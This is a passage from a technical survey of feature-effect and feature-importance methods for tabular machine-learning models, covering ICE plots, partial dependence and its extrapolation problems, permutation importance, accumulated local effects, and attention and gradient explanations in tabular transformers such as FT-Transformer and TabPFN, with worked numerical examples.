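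*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) developed this idea into ICE plots, which draw every row's curve. In the example, half the ICE curves slope up and half slope down. ICE plots need no predictions beyond those already made for PD. The paper also proposed a centred version, which subtracts each curve's value at a chosen point so that all the curves meet there, and a version that plots each curve's slope. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, all the slope curves coincide.

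One example uses data from a trial of two treatments for depression, cognitive therapy and the drug paroxetine. The model predicted symptoms after 15 weeks for 156 patients, and its partial dependence curve for treatment was flat. But for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by −3 to +3 points, a clinically important range. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

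A model with 38 inputs and only 156 patients could easily have learned such differences from noise. Goldstein and colleagues therefore hid the real plot among 19 others made from simulated data in which the treatment effect was the same for everyone. The real plot clearly stood out, which is good evidence that the effect varies between patients, but the test doesn't show whether marital status is the reason.

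### Splitting the data into regions

An ICE plot with thousands of curves is hard to read, and it doesn't identify which other feature makes the curves differ. Colouring the curves by a second feature helps only if the analyst guesses the right one. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents GADGET, a method that searches for that feature automatically. GADGET splits the data in two, as a decision tree does, choosing the split that leaves the centred curves within each part as similar as possible. It can then split each part again.

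In the example with opposite slopes, the curves have values of +1 and −1 at x₁ = 1, so their variance is 1. Splitting the rows at x₂ = 0 reduces the variance to zero in both parts, while splitting on an unrelated feature leaves it at about 1. The PD curve for one part then rises and the other falls. On a bike-rental dataset, this kind of split showed that the hour of the day affected predicted rentals differently on working days and other days.

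An earlier method, REPID, finds separate regions for each feature, so the regions for income may not match the regions for age. GADGET can look for one set of regions that suits several features. Other methods cluster the ICE curves by shape and then look for an explanation of the clusters. Herbinger and colleagues say this can produce misleading interpretations.

The H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu proposed in 2008, can indicate whether such a search is worthwhile. It compares the model with the sum of two PD functions, one for the chosen feature and one for all the others together:

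H² = Σ (f − PD₁ − PD_rest)² / Σ f²

with all three functions centred on zero. In the example, if x₁ is spread evenly around zero, both PD functions are zero and H² is 1, so the whole variation comes from the interaction. For values between 0 and 1, there is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction.

### Predictions for rows that could not exist

Step 2 can also create impossible rows, a problem that ICE curves and regions don't solve. In the credit data, setting everyone's income to €200,000 while keeping their debt-to-income ratios implies that people with modest incomes owe far more than they do. The model has to extrapolate to such rows, and its predictions for them count as much as any others in the average.

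A small example shows how much this can matter. Let x₂ always equal x₁, let both be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the model be

f = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)²

On real rows the second term is zero, so the prediction is just x₁. But PD combines each value of x₁ with every value of x₂:

PD(x₁) = x₁ + 10[(x₁ − ½)² + 1/12]

| x₁ | Prediction on real rows | PD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
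| 1 | 1 | 4.33 |

The PD curve falls until x₁ = 0.45, although predictions on real rows rise throughout. Even the curve's lowest point, about 1.31, is higher than the prediction for any real row. If the 10 in the model were −10, PD would be −3.33, −0.33 and −2.33, but the predictions on real rows would be identical, so no amount of data of this kind could show which model is better.

Trained models have milder versions of this problem. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) generated data in which only x₁ affected the outcome, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The predictions of random forests, which average many decision trees, depended little on x₂ where there were data. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, they depended on both features. Each tree groups a point in these corners with training rows that may resemble it in x₁ or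 only in x₂. Neural networks' predictions varied much more between training runs in those corners than near the data.

Correlated features do not make PD misleading for linear regression, because the PD curve is always a straight line whose slope is the fitted coefficient. Hooker and Mentch conclude that PD becomes misleading when a flexible model is fitted to correlated features, which is very common in practice.

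Marking each row's real value on its ICE curve shows some of the places where the curve extrapolates. In a model of wine quality from Goldstein and colleagues, the curves for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH rose and then turned upwards, but no real wines lay on the upward part.

Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the realistic part of each curve can credit one feature with another's effect. If f = x₂ and x₂ always equals x₁, the PD curve for x₁ is correctly flat at 0.5, whereas the average over realistic rows rises from 0 to 1. Friedman had rejected this kind of averaging for the same reason. Accumulated local effects, the subject of the next section, are meant to avoid both this error and the use of unrealistic rows.

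### Permutation importance

Shuffling a column has the same fault. Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, measures how much a model's error grows when software puts one column's values in random order:

importance of feature j = average loss with column j shuffled − average loss on the original data

Each shuffled value is realistic by itself, but its combination with the other features may not be. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling pregnancy status in data that also record gender makes the model make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

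In the numerical example, suppose the true outcome is x₁, so the model makes no errors on real rows. Shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 6.67, and shuffling x₁ raises it to 6.83. Always predicting the average outcome would give an error of only 0.083. By this measure x₂ is very important, although a model without it could be just as accurate.

Hooker and Mentch found the same bias in a simulation with ten features. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 ranked above three others that had the same effect on the outcome, and often above one with a 20% larger coefficient. This happened with random forests and neural networks but not with linear regression.

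Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. They transform every column to a bell-shaped distribution, then convert the shuffled values back, which keeps them within the observed range. In a regression with pairwise interactions fitted to Boston house prices, this reduced the importance of ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, from about 220 to 0.72. The variance of the prices was only 84, so the first figure mostly reflected absurd predictions.

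The other models were less affected. In a neural network, ordinary shuffling made access to highways look about four times as important as restricted shuffling did, and in a random forest the difference was much smaller. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a price outside their range, even for an unusual row, whereas the regression can. Shapley values can have the same problem. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0, the regression's Shapley value for property tax was 448.

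Restricted shuffling has its own drawback, because it measures only the information a feature adds beyond the others. If x₂ always equals x₁, restricted shuffling changes neither feature and both get a score of zero, even if the model depends only on them. Removing one feature and retraining the model gives the same result, because the new model can use the other one instead.

### Is the question about the model or the data?

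A good defence of PD is that it correctly describes the model. In the numerical example, f does return 11 for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and averaging such outputs is a correct calculation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) makes the causal version of this argument for Shapley values, which require the same choice about how to fill in the other features. The aim is to find what happens to the output when someone sets one input, and anyone running the model can change income without changing debt ratio, even though the two are linked in the world. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) restates the argument by separating a model's inputs from the real quantities they record.

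*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the better way to fill in the other features depends on the application. PD suits someone checking the model itself. For example, a lender may want to know how its credit model would react to an applicant who overstates their income, or to a typing error in the income column. Both can produce feature combinations that were not in the training data, and the model will still score them.

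*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses PD in this way for prostate cancer. In a model trained on 68,345 patients, the curves for tumour stage and two other clinical measures rose and fell in ways that clinicians considered wrong. A second model, trained with constraints based on their opinions, had smoother curves and the same overall accuracy. The irregularities also appeared at common values of each measure, but extrapolation could still have caused them, because a common value can form a rare combination with the rest of a patient's record. Either way, the clinicians had a reason to want a different model.

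The defence doesn't help a researcher who wants to learn from the curve how risk changes with income in the population. For that purpose, predictions for impossible applicants are errors. Even without extrapolation, PD shows associations the model has learned, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against using it to answer causal questions. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to the claim that most users want an explanation of the model, because that claim already values understanding models over understanding the world.

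The defence also seems weaker for the average than for the individual predictions. PD gives equal weight to combinations of feature values that could reach the model and combinations that never will, and the curve doesn't distinguish them. An auditor worried about a particular kind of unusual input would do better to test it directly.

### How far the curves move

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, analysed how much effect curves can change when either the data or the model changes. For a fixed model whose predictions lie between −B and B, they prove that

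|change in PD| ≤ 2B · d

where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. For predicted probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, B is 1. The bound could be half as large, because subtracting ½ from every prediction leaves the change in PD the same and reduces B to ½.

One of their examples is a model that returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For positive x₁, PD is the share of rows with a positive x₂. If that share rises from 50% to 70%, PD rises from 0.5 to 0.7 for positive x₁ and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 for negative x₁, so the flat curve becomes a step. A lender who redraws the curve for a new group of applicants could therefore see a different effect from the same model.

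In experiments with small neural networks, PD plots were on average more robust to changes in the data than curves that average only over rows near each feature value. But someone who controls the data behind a PD plot can sometimes manipulate its shape without changing the model.

If the model changes but the data stay the same, PD can change by at most the largest difference between the two models' predictions on any possible input. Possible inputs include unrealistic ones, so two models can make similar predictions on real data and still have very different PD curves. For example, the two models with 10 and −10 agree on every real row, but their PD curves differ by 6.67 at x₁ = 0.

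Baniecki and colleagues also ran a version of the randomised-weights check on networks trained on six datasets, adding noise to one layer after another. The partial dependence curves changed, as they should, but accumulated local effects often changed far less, which the researchers count as a failure.

Like saliency maps, PD curves can differ between equally accurate models. *Performance is not enough* (2023) presents a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network that each explain 72.9% of the variance in the same data. Their PD curves all show a strong effect of x₁, but not all show it as linear, and the effects of the other two features differ between models.

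Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, looked for such disagreement in 35 datasets. For each dataset, they trained up to about 20 models, kept those with an error within 5% of the lowest, and averaged their PD curves. They then computed a 95% interval for the average and measured coverage, the share of the best model's curve that lay inside the interval. In six datasets, only one model met the 5% criterion. Coverage was below 70% in 15 of the other 29, and tended to be lower where a larger share of the models met the criterion (correlation −0.53).

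Cavus and colleagues take this as a sign that more good models bring more conflicting explanations. But part of the pattern probably comes from the measure. An interval for an average narrows as more models are included, so a single model's curve is more likely to fall outside it even if the models disagree no more than before. With only two models, the interval runs from one curve to the other, so it should always contain the best model's curve. Coverage was 100% in four of the five datasets listed with exactly two such models, and 96% in the fifth. The spread of the individual curves would be a better measure of disagreement.

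*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) also compares PD curves across models with nearly equal accuracy, and treats agreement as strong evidence that an effect is real and not specific to one model. Agreement rules out the quirks of a single model, but all the models learn from the same data. If a feature is only correlated with the real cause of the symptoms, every curve may show the same misleading effect.

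## Accumulated local effects

PD goes wrong with correlated features because it averages predictions for rows that could hardly exist. The obvious repair is to average only over rows that already lie close to the value on the horizontal axis. For an income of €50,000, software would take the applicants who earn between, say, €48,000 and €52,000 and average their predictions. Statisticians call the resulting curve a marginal plot, or M plot:

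M(x) = E[f(x, X_rest) | X = x]

The vertical bar restricts the average to rows where the feature actually has the value x. The name is confusing because some software also uses it for PD plots.

As Hooker and Mentch warned, an M plot can credit one feature with another's effect. If f = x₂ and x₂ always equals x₁, the M plot for x₁ rises although the model ignores x₁. The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* gives the example of a model that prices houses only by their number of rooms. The M plot for living area still rises, because larger houses have more rooms.

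An M plot correctly shows how the average prediction differs between groups of real applicants, but it doesn't isolate the effect of income on the model's predictions.

### Averaging changes instead of predictions

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, kept the nearby rows but averaged changes in the prediction instead of the prediction itself. The paper became a journal article with Jingyu Zhu in 2020. It defines the accumulated local effect as

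ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x at (z, X_rest) | X = z] dz − c

where the integral runs from just below the smallest observed value up to x. The derivative ∂f/∂x is the slope of the prediction as the chosen feature changes, and the constant c makes the curve average zero over the data. In practice, software replaces the slopes with differences, so the method also works for decision trees:

1. Split the feature's range into K intervals, usually with equal numbers of rows in each.
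2. For every row, make two predictions, one with the feature at the lower edge of the row's interval and one with it at the upper edge. Leave the other columns alone.
3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains x.
5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over all rows.

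If f = x₂, moving x₁ changes nothing, so every difference is zero and the curve is flat, as it should be.

The model f = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)², with x₂ always equal to x₁, is a harder test, because its PD curve was badly distorted. Take ten intervals of width 0.1, and suppose that the one from 0.4 to 0.5 contains three rows:

| x₁ and x₂ in the data | Prediction with x₁ = 0.4 | Prediction with x₁ = 0.5 | Difference |
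|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.404 | 0.564 | 0.16 |
| 0.44 | 0.416 | 0.536 | 0.12 |
| 0.49 | 0.481 | 0.501 | 0.02 |

The average difference is 0.10, equal to the width of the interval. With rows spread evenly, each of the ten intervals adds about 0.1, so the total rises from 0 to 1. Centring the total gives the straight line x₁ − 0.5, which matches how predictions change on real rows. Changing the 10 in the model to −10 leaves this curve the same, but it moved the PD curve by 6.67 at x₁ = 0.

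The three differences are unequal because the method still uses some unreal rows, such as x₁ = 0.5 with x₂ = 0.42. No row moves further than the width of its interval, so ALE keeps extrapolation small but doesn't eliminate it. The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make the same prediction on every real row in this example, yet the ALE curve for x₁ rises for the first model and is flat for the second. Each curve describes its model correctly, but both models fit the data equally well, so ALE can't show which one is right.

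### Tests on trees, neural networks and census data

Apley generated 200 points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁, with x₁ + x₂² as the true outcome, and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The ALE curves came close to the true straight line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂. The PD curve for x₁ was much too high at low values of x₁, because the tree overestimated the outcome where x₁ is low and x₂ is high, a region with no data.

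Fifty neural networks, each trained on a fresh and slightly noisy sample, gave a similar result. Their cross-validated accuracy was close to the theoretical maximum. Their ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of their PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful, and an analyst could not have detected this from the networks' accuracy alone.

These tests suit ALE well because the true function is the sum of the two features' effects. Apley shows that when a model is additive in this way, ALE recovers each feature's effect exactly, up to a constant. PD has the same property, so its errors here came from fitted models that stopped being additive where they had no data.

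PD and ALE curves may hardly differ on real data. Apley also trained an ensemble of trees on US census records for 30,162 people to predict who earned more than $50,000, and the two curves were nearly identical. The textbook chapter reports the same result in its author's own applications, even with correlated features. Correlation is therefore a reason to check a PD curve, but it doesn't prove the curve is wrong.

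Each ALE curve took about 9 seconds to compute on a laptop, and each PD curve took about 9 minutes. ALE needs two predictions per row however many intervals there are, so an ALE curve for 10,000 loan applicants needs 20,000 predictions, compared with 200,000 for a PD curve with 20 income values.

### Choosing the intervals

There is no standard way to choose the number of intervals, according to *ALE (Accumulated Local Effects)*, a documentation page for the Python toolbox PiML. Too few make the curve inaccurate, and too many give it lots of small ups and downs. The estimated curve is a straight line within each interval (Fritz, *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features*), so the plot doesn't show predicted risk falling and then rising again inside one wide interval.

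More intervals leave fewer rows in each, which makes the averages noisier. The noise also accumulates, because an error in one interval shifts every later point on the curve. For the census data, Apley used 500 intervals of about 60 people each. A small dataset needs far fewer intervals.

Intervals with equal numbers of rows avoid empty stretches, but their widths can vary widely. Suppose the top 2% of applicants earn between €150,000 and €2 million. With 50 intervals, they all fall into the last one, and the software computes a prediction for someone on €160,000 as if they earned €2 million. This brings back the extrapolation that ALE was supposed to avoid, so the ends of a curve for a skewed feature are unreliable. Marking the interval edges on the horizontal axis at least shows which intervals are wide.

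### Categories without a natural order

ALE adds up changes in one direction, so the feature's values need an order. Education level has a natural order, but type of employment doesn't. For features without one, the textbook chapter suggests putting similar categories next to each other. To measure similarity, software compares the distributions of every other feature for each pair of categories and adds up the differences. Multidimensional scaling then places the categories along a line so that similar ones are close together.

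Moving each row only to a neighbouring category keeps the altered rows fairly realistic, but the order of the categories can affect the result. If the order is "employed", "self-employed", "retired", the effect of "retired" relative to "employed" is the sum of two steps. If "retired" comes directly after "employed", the effect is a single step measured on different people. The two results can differ if employment type interacts with other features; otherwise they agree.

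### Two features at once

A second-order ALE plot shows the interaction between two features as a coloured map. The software divides the two features' ranges into a grid of cells and makes four predictions for each row, one at each corner of its cell. It then measures how much the effect of one feature changes when the other moves from its lower edge to its upper edge:

[f(high, high) − f(low, high)] − [f(high, low) − f(low, low)]

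A two-feature ALE plot averages the second-order differences in the model's predictions within each cell, adds up the averages across the grid and subtracts the separate effects of both features. If the features don't interact, the plot is zero everywhere. A two-feature PD plot, by contrast, normally shows the total effect of both features.

This makes the map easy to misread. In the census model, raising weekly working hours from 35 to 80 lowered the interaction value by 0.5 for 75-year-olds, but their predicted chance of a high income still rose. With the separate effect of hours added back, the prediction increased by about 0.6 on the model's log-odds scale. The drop in the interaction value meant only that this increase was smaller than average.

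Correlated features also leave many cells empty. Apley fills each empty cell with the value from the nearest occupied one and marks the filled cells with black rectangles, so readers can tell which parts of the map are based on data.

### Gradients, spread and bootstrap intervals

DALE, a variant by Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, uses the model's gradient at each real row instead of two predictions at the interval edges. It averages the gradients within an interval and multiplies the average by the interval's width. In the worked example, the gradient for x₁ is 1 + 20(x₁ − x₂), which equals 1 on every real row, so DALE gives the correct slope without creating any artificial rows. Computing the gradients for all features together also saves time when there are many columns. DALE doesn't work for ordinary tree ensembles, because their gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

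Opposite effects cancel out in ALE, as they do in PD. In the earlier example, where half the rows have a slope of +1 and half a slope of −1, the ALE curve is also flat. RHALE, a later method from the same group, adds the standard deviation of the local effects in each interval. Here the average effect is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, which shows that the effect varies between rows even though the curve is flat. RHALE also adjusts the widths of the intervals, which Heiß and colleagues describe as balancing bias against variance.

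*Improving interpretability in machine learning using confidence intervals in ALE plots* (2025) presents AleCI, an R package that adds bootstrap intervals to ALE plots for both numerical and categorical features. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recomputes the curve for each sample. The meaning of the resulting band depends on whether the software also retrains the model each time. If it only resamples the rows, the band can be very narrow even when a retrained model would give quite a different curve.

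### From a curve to an importance score

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) turns ALE curves into importance scores. The simplest score is the variance of the curve over the data. In the worked example, this score is 0.083 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Permutation importance gave 6.83 and 6.67, and restricted shuffling would give zero for both. For a linear model, a feature's ALE score depends only on its own coefficient and spread, however strongly it is correlated with other features.

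A flat curve gets a score of zero even if opposite effects cancel out to produce it, so Zhu and Apley also define a total-effect score. The software links single differences across the intervals to form many separate curves, rather than averaging the differences within each interval. It then takes the variance over all the curves. In the example with opposite slopes, half the curves rise and half fall. If x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the total-effect score is 1/3, compared with 0 for the average curve.

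The result depends on which differences the software links. The quickest method links the smallest differences across intervals, then the second smallest, and so on. For models whose predictions jump abruptly, such as random forests, this makes noise look like interaction. A slower method links rows with similar values of the other features, which largely corrects this.

Zhu and Apley tested the scores on 10,000 simulated rows. Three features had equally strong separate effects, x₁ and x₂ also interacted, and x₄ had no effect. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ was 0.9. The table shows the square roots of the scores for a random forest, so only the order within each column is comparable:

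| Feature | ALE, average curve | ALE, total effect (slower version) | Permutation | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.208 | 1.685 | 2.292 | 1.276 |
| x₂ | 1.188 | 1.648 | 1.865 | 1.049 |
| x₃ | 1.218 | 1.237 | 2.007 | 1.370 |
| x₄ | 0.009 | 0.041 | 0.154 | 0.017 |

Because of the interaction, x₁ and x₂ should rank above x₃. On the forest, the total-effect score ranked them correctly, but permutation and Shapley scores put x₃ above x₂. On a neural network with about the same accuracy, all three methods gave the right order. The forest predicted much less accurately outside the range of the data, which probably explains the difference. The test slightly favours ALE, since Zhu and Apley designed the interaction to have no effect on the average ALE curves, but most definitions of importance would rank x₃ third.

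Comparing the two ALE scores can also reveal interactions. In a neural network that predicted hourly bike rentals, the working-day feature scored only 0.090 for its average curve but 0.561 for its total effect, the second-highest total of ten features. A second-order plot explained the gap by showing that the rush-hour peaks appeared only on working days.

Each ALE score took at most about 3 seconds to compute. Permutation scores took between 10 seconds and a minute per feature, and Shapley scores took 12 to 40 minutes.

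### How much of a curve is error

Even a correctly computed curve is an estimate. It comes from one trained model and a limited number of rows, and it may differ from the curve that the true relationship would produce. In their March 2026 study, Heiß and colleagues split the expected squared error at each point of a PD or ALE curve as follows:

expected squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

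Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training runs, and model variance is how much the curve changes from one trained model to another. The two estimation terms come from computing the curve from a finite set of rows.

PD has no estimation bias if the rows weren't used to train the model. ALE can still have some, because its intervals have a finite width and some may be empty. Estimation variance for both methods comes from interactions. If a feature doesn't interact with any other, all the rows in an interval give the same difference, so it doesn't matter which rows the sample contains. Otherwise, ALE's variance is closer to K/n than to PD's 1/n, because each step of the curve uses the rows from only one interval.

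Analysts disagree about whether to draw these curves with training data or with held-out data. Training data usually provide more rows, but an overfitted model may behave unusually on them. Heiß and colleagues compared three procedures on simulated data for which they knew the true curves:

- **Training:** train on all the rows and draw the curve with the same rows.
- **Validation:** train on 80% of the rows and draw the curve with the other 20%.
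- **Cross-validation:** repeat the 80/20 split five times, so that every row is held out once, and average the five curves.

They used three functions, two sample sizes and two kinds of model. One was a generalised additive model (GAM), which here added up smooth curves for single features and pairs. The other was XGBoost, an ensemble of trees. Each came in a well-tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one, and each experiment ran 30 times. The table shows the mean squared error for a feature with a correlation of 0.9 to another, for the tuned models and 1,250 rows:

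| Model and curve | Training | Validation | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, PD | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| GAM, ALE | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
| XGBoost, PD | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| XGBoost, ALE | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

Validation data gave the largest error in every row, and ALE was affected most. The validation set had only 250 observations for about 100 intervals, so some intervals were probably empty. Any extra bias from using training data was negligible by comparison.

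The table also shows that, for XGBoost, the error of the PD curve was about 17 times that of the ALE curve, which Heiß and colleagues don't emphasise. Nearly all of the PD error was bias, so averaging more models would not have helped. For the GAM, both errors were small. This is what one would expect if XGBoost's trees extrapolated badly into the empty corners and the GAM's smooth curves extrapolated well.

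Heiß and colleagues conclude that drawing curves with training data is safe in practice and often better. They recommend cross-validation if the model may be overfitted, because averaging several models reduces model variance. For one feature in an overfitted XGBoost model, cross-validation cut the variance of the PD curve from 0.226 to 0.129.

The advice comes from low-dimensional simulations with two kinds of model. The validation set was much smaller than the training set, so the comparison mainly shows how having fewer rows worsens the estimates. The study also doesn't help with choosing the number of intervals, because it used the same intervals for the true and estimated ALE curves.

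### A curve that no applicant follows

Each part of an ALE curve is based on data from different people. In the credit model, applicants who earn about €20,000 determine the slope near €20,000, and those who earn about €80,000 determine the slope there. If the curve falls by 10 percentage points between the two incomes, the predicted risk for a given applicant on €20,000 would not necessarily fall by 10 points if they earned €80,000.

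The curve can even have a shape that no individual's predictions have. Let f = x₁x₂, where both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. For any single row, the prediction changes with x₁ along a straight line whose slope is x₂. Among rows where x₁ = z, the average slope is ρz, and adding up these slopes gives

ALE(x₁) = ρ(x₁² − 1)/2

Apley's 2016 version omits the division by 2, but the shape is the same. With a positive correlation, the curve is a U. For a row with x₂ = −1, the prediction falls across the whole range, including the right half, where the U rises. The PD curve is flat at zero, which doesn't describe that row either. Apley argues that neither curve means much by itself when the interaction is this strong, and that the second-order plot is essential. PiML's documentation advises against interpreting effects across intervals whenever features are strongly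 correlated.

ALE also describes the model, not causes in the world. Zhu and Apley illustrate this with scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C. A model that uses only citrus consumption would correctly predict a lower risk of scurvy for sailors who ate more of it. But boiled citrus juice didn't protect them, because boiling destroys the vitamin. No plot of the model could have shown this, since vitamin C was not an input. Similarly, a falling ALE curve for income doesn't show that a pay rise would make someone more likely to repay a loan.

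### When partial dependence is the better choice

If a feature is nearly independent of the others, PD extrapolates little and ALE's extra noise is a disadvantage. In one simulation by Heiß and colleagues with independent features, the variance for an interacting feature in a tuned XGBoost model was 0.022 for PD and 0.034 for ALE, both drawn with the training data. For the overfitted version, the variances were 0.086 for PD and 1.025 for ALE. PD is also easier to explain. The textbook chapter therefore recommends drawing both curves and interpreting the PD curve if they look the same.

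PD can also be preferable when a model multiplies one feature's effect by the effect of the others, because PD usually recovers the shape of that feature's effect even if the features are correlated. ALE is guaranteed to recover this shape only if the features are independent, although Apley doubts that recovering it is always desirable when they are correlated.

The case for PD is strongest when the goal is to learn how a model treats unusual rows. The textbook chapter describes a model that adds two correlated features, except in a corner without data (x₁ above 0.7 and x₂ below 0.3), where it always predicts 2. This corner makes the PD curves jump, while the ALE curves are straight lines. ALE is the better choice for seeing how a model treats realistic applicants, but a lender worried about mistyped incomes needs to know about such corners. If the model will later receive data with a different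 distribution, the chapter recommends simulating those data and drawing ALE curves on them.

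## Attention and gradient importance in transformers for tables

PD and ALE use only a model's predictions, not its internal computations. Many newer models for tables are transformers, so people also explain them with attention maps and gradients, as they do for text. Applying these methods to tables avoids some of the difficulties they have with text but adds others.

### From a row to a set of tokens

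Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, introduced the FT-Transformer, which turns each column of a row into one token. If column j is numerical and has the value xⱼ, its embedding is

Tⱼ = bⱼ + xⱼ · Wⱼ

where bⱼ and Wⱼ are vectors that the model learns for that column. With b = (0.1, 0.3) and W = (0.5, −0.2), for example, a rescaled income of 2 becomes (1.1, −0.1). For a categorical column, the model adds bⱼ to a learned vector for the category. It also adds a summary token, which works like BERT's classification token, and computes the prediction from that token's final vector. An applicant in the credit model, with 14 columns, becomes 15 tokens.

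The token for income means the same thing in every row, unlike the third token of a film review. All the attention grids have the same size and labels, so it makes sense to average them over applicants.

Integrated gradients also benefit because Tⱼ changes in proportion to xⱼ, so a straight line between the embeddings of two incomes passes only through embeddings of other incomes, unlike a line between the embeddings of two words. Categorical columns are more like words, since no category lies halfway between "employed" and "retired". The path also changes all columns at once, so it can still pass through implausible applicants.

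### Attention across columns and across rows

The FT-Transformer processes one row at a time, so its attention runs only between columns. For example, one attention weight shows how much the token for an applicant's income takes from the token for the same applicant's debt ratio.

A tabular foundation model takes a set of labelled rows, called the context, together with the rows to predict, and fills in the missing labels without further training. TabPFN v2, a widely used example, keeps separate tokens for different parts of each row and alternates between column attention, which works as in the FT-Transformer, and row attention. Row attention lets the token for one applicant's income draw on the incomes of other applicants, so a large weight there refers to another applicant, not a column.

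Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, cite evidence that TabPFN v2 predicts partly by a weighted vote among the rows of the context. A map of column attention does not show this vote, or the comparisons between rows that the model needs to learn which columns matter. Another foundation model, TabDPT, represents each row as a single token, so it has no column attention to display.

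### When a token does not stand for one column

In TabPFN-2.5, a later version, tokens don't correspond to single columns. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* that the default software for regression adds a transformed copy of every column and one extra "fingerprint" feature. The model then combines every three consecutive features into one token. The 14 columns of the credit model would become 29 features and 10 tokens, plus one for the label. If income shares a token with the number of dependants, the attention weight doesn't show which of them mattered. Zhao and colleagues note that splitting such a score between columns requires an extra assumption or a change to the model's input.

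Grouping features can also complicate experiments. Gupta and colleagues tested the model on y = a·b + c and labelled its three feature tokens a, b and c, although they say the model makes those tokens from seven features in groups of three. Removing the token labelled c changed the prediction by only 1%, even though c accounts for half the variance of y. One possible explanation is that this token contained only the fingerprint feature.

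TabPFN v2 groups features in pairs and may drop some columns. Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (*TabPFN-Wide*, 2025) had to stop it from grouping, adding or dropping features before they could read its attention by column. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that TabICL, another foundation model, adds a position signal to the columns, which changes the attention weights even though column order has no meaning. These models also average their predictions over several column orders, and each order has its own attention maps.

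### Attention and integrated gradients in the FT-Transformer

Gorishniy and colleagues tested whether attention ranks columns by importance. For each row i, they averaged the attention from the summary token over all H heads and L layers, then averaged the result over n rows:

p = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ, where pᵢ = (1/HL) Σ pᵢₕₗ

Here pᵢₕₗ is the summary token's attention to the columns in head h of layer l. Gorishniy and colleagues compared the attention-based ranking of columns, and the ranking from integrated gradients, with permutation importance. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices with eight columns, the rank correlation with permutation importance was 0.81 for attention and 0.84 for integrated gradients. The standard deviations over five training runs were 0.05 and 0.08, so the difference is negligible. From the results on eight datasets, they concluded that the two methods perform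 similarly.

Attention takes only one forward pass per row, while permutation importance takes one more pass than there are columns. Integrated gradients can be orders of magnitude slower than attention.

Gorishniy and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show that attention and integrated gradients agree. If two rankings have Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 with a third, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from about 0.36 to almost 1. Dubbeldam and colleagues describe the test as showing a high correlation between attention and integrated gradients, but the test didn't measure that correlation.

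Permutation importance is also an imperfect standard because it tends to overrate correlated columns, and a method could match it closely by overrating the same columns. Because the test compares averages over a whole dataset, it provides little evidence about whether an attention map correctly explains one applicant's score.

### Recovering known relationships between columns

An attention grid also has a weight for every pair of columns, and researchers in several papers interpret these weights as showing how the columns are related. In October 2025, Dubbeldam and colleagues tested this interpretation on synthetic tables with ten columns, including the target. They knew which pairs were directly related, meaning that the two columns remained dependent once all the others were known. In a chain x₀ – x₁ – x₂, for example, x₀ and x₂ are not directly related, because x₀ adds no information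 about x₂ once x₁ is known.

They trained an FT-Transformer and three graph neural networks to predict the target, then extracted a strength for each pair of features. For the FT-Transformer, this was the attention averaged over rows, heads and layers, corrected for each token's attention to itself. They evaluated the strengths by ROC AUC, which here is the chance that a directly related pair scores higher than an unrelated one. It was about 0.5 for all four models, no better than guessing, and training on up to 100,000 rows didn't help. BDgraph, a statistical method designed to find such relationships, scored close to 1 on data with linear relationships and reasonably well on nonlinear data.

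This is strong evidence against using the grid as a map of the data, but weaker evidence about whether attention describes the model. Ten columns form 45 pairs, and only nine include the target. The other 36 are pairs of inputs, which a model may not need to relate to predict well. In the linear data, the best prediction is a weighted sum of the columns directly related to the target, and no inputs interact in the sense the H-statistic measures, so a model could make that prediction perfectly and still fail most of the test.

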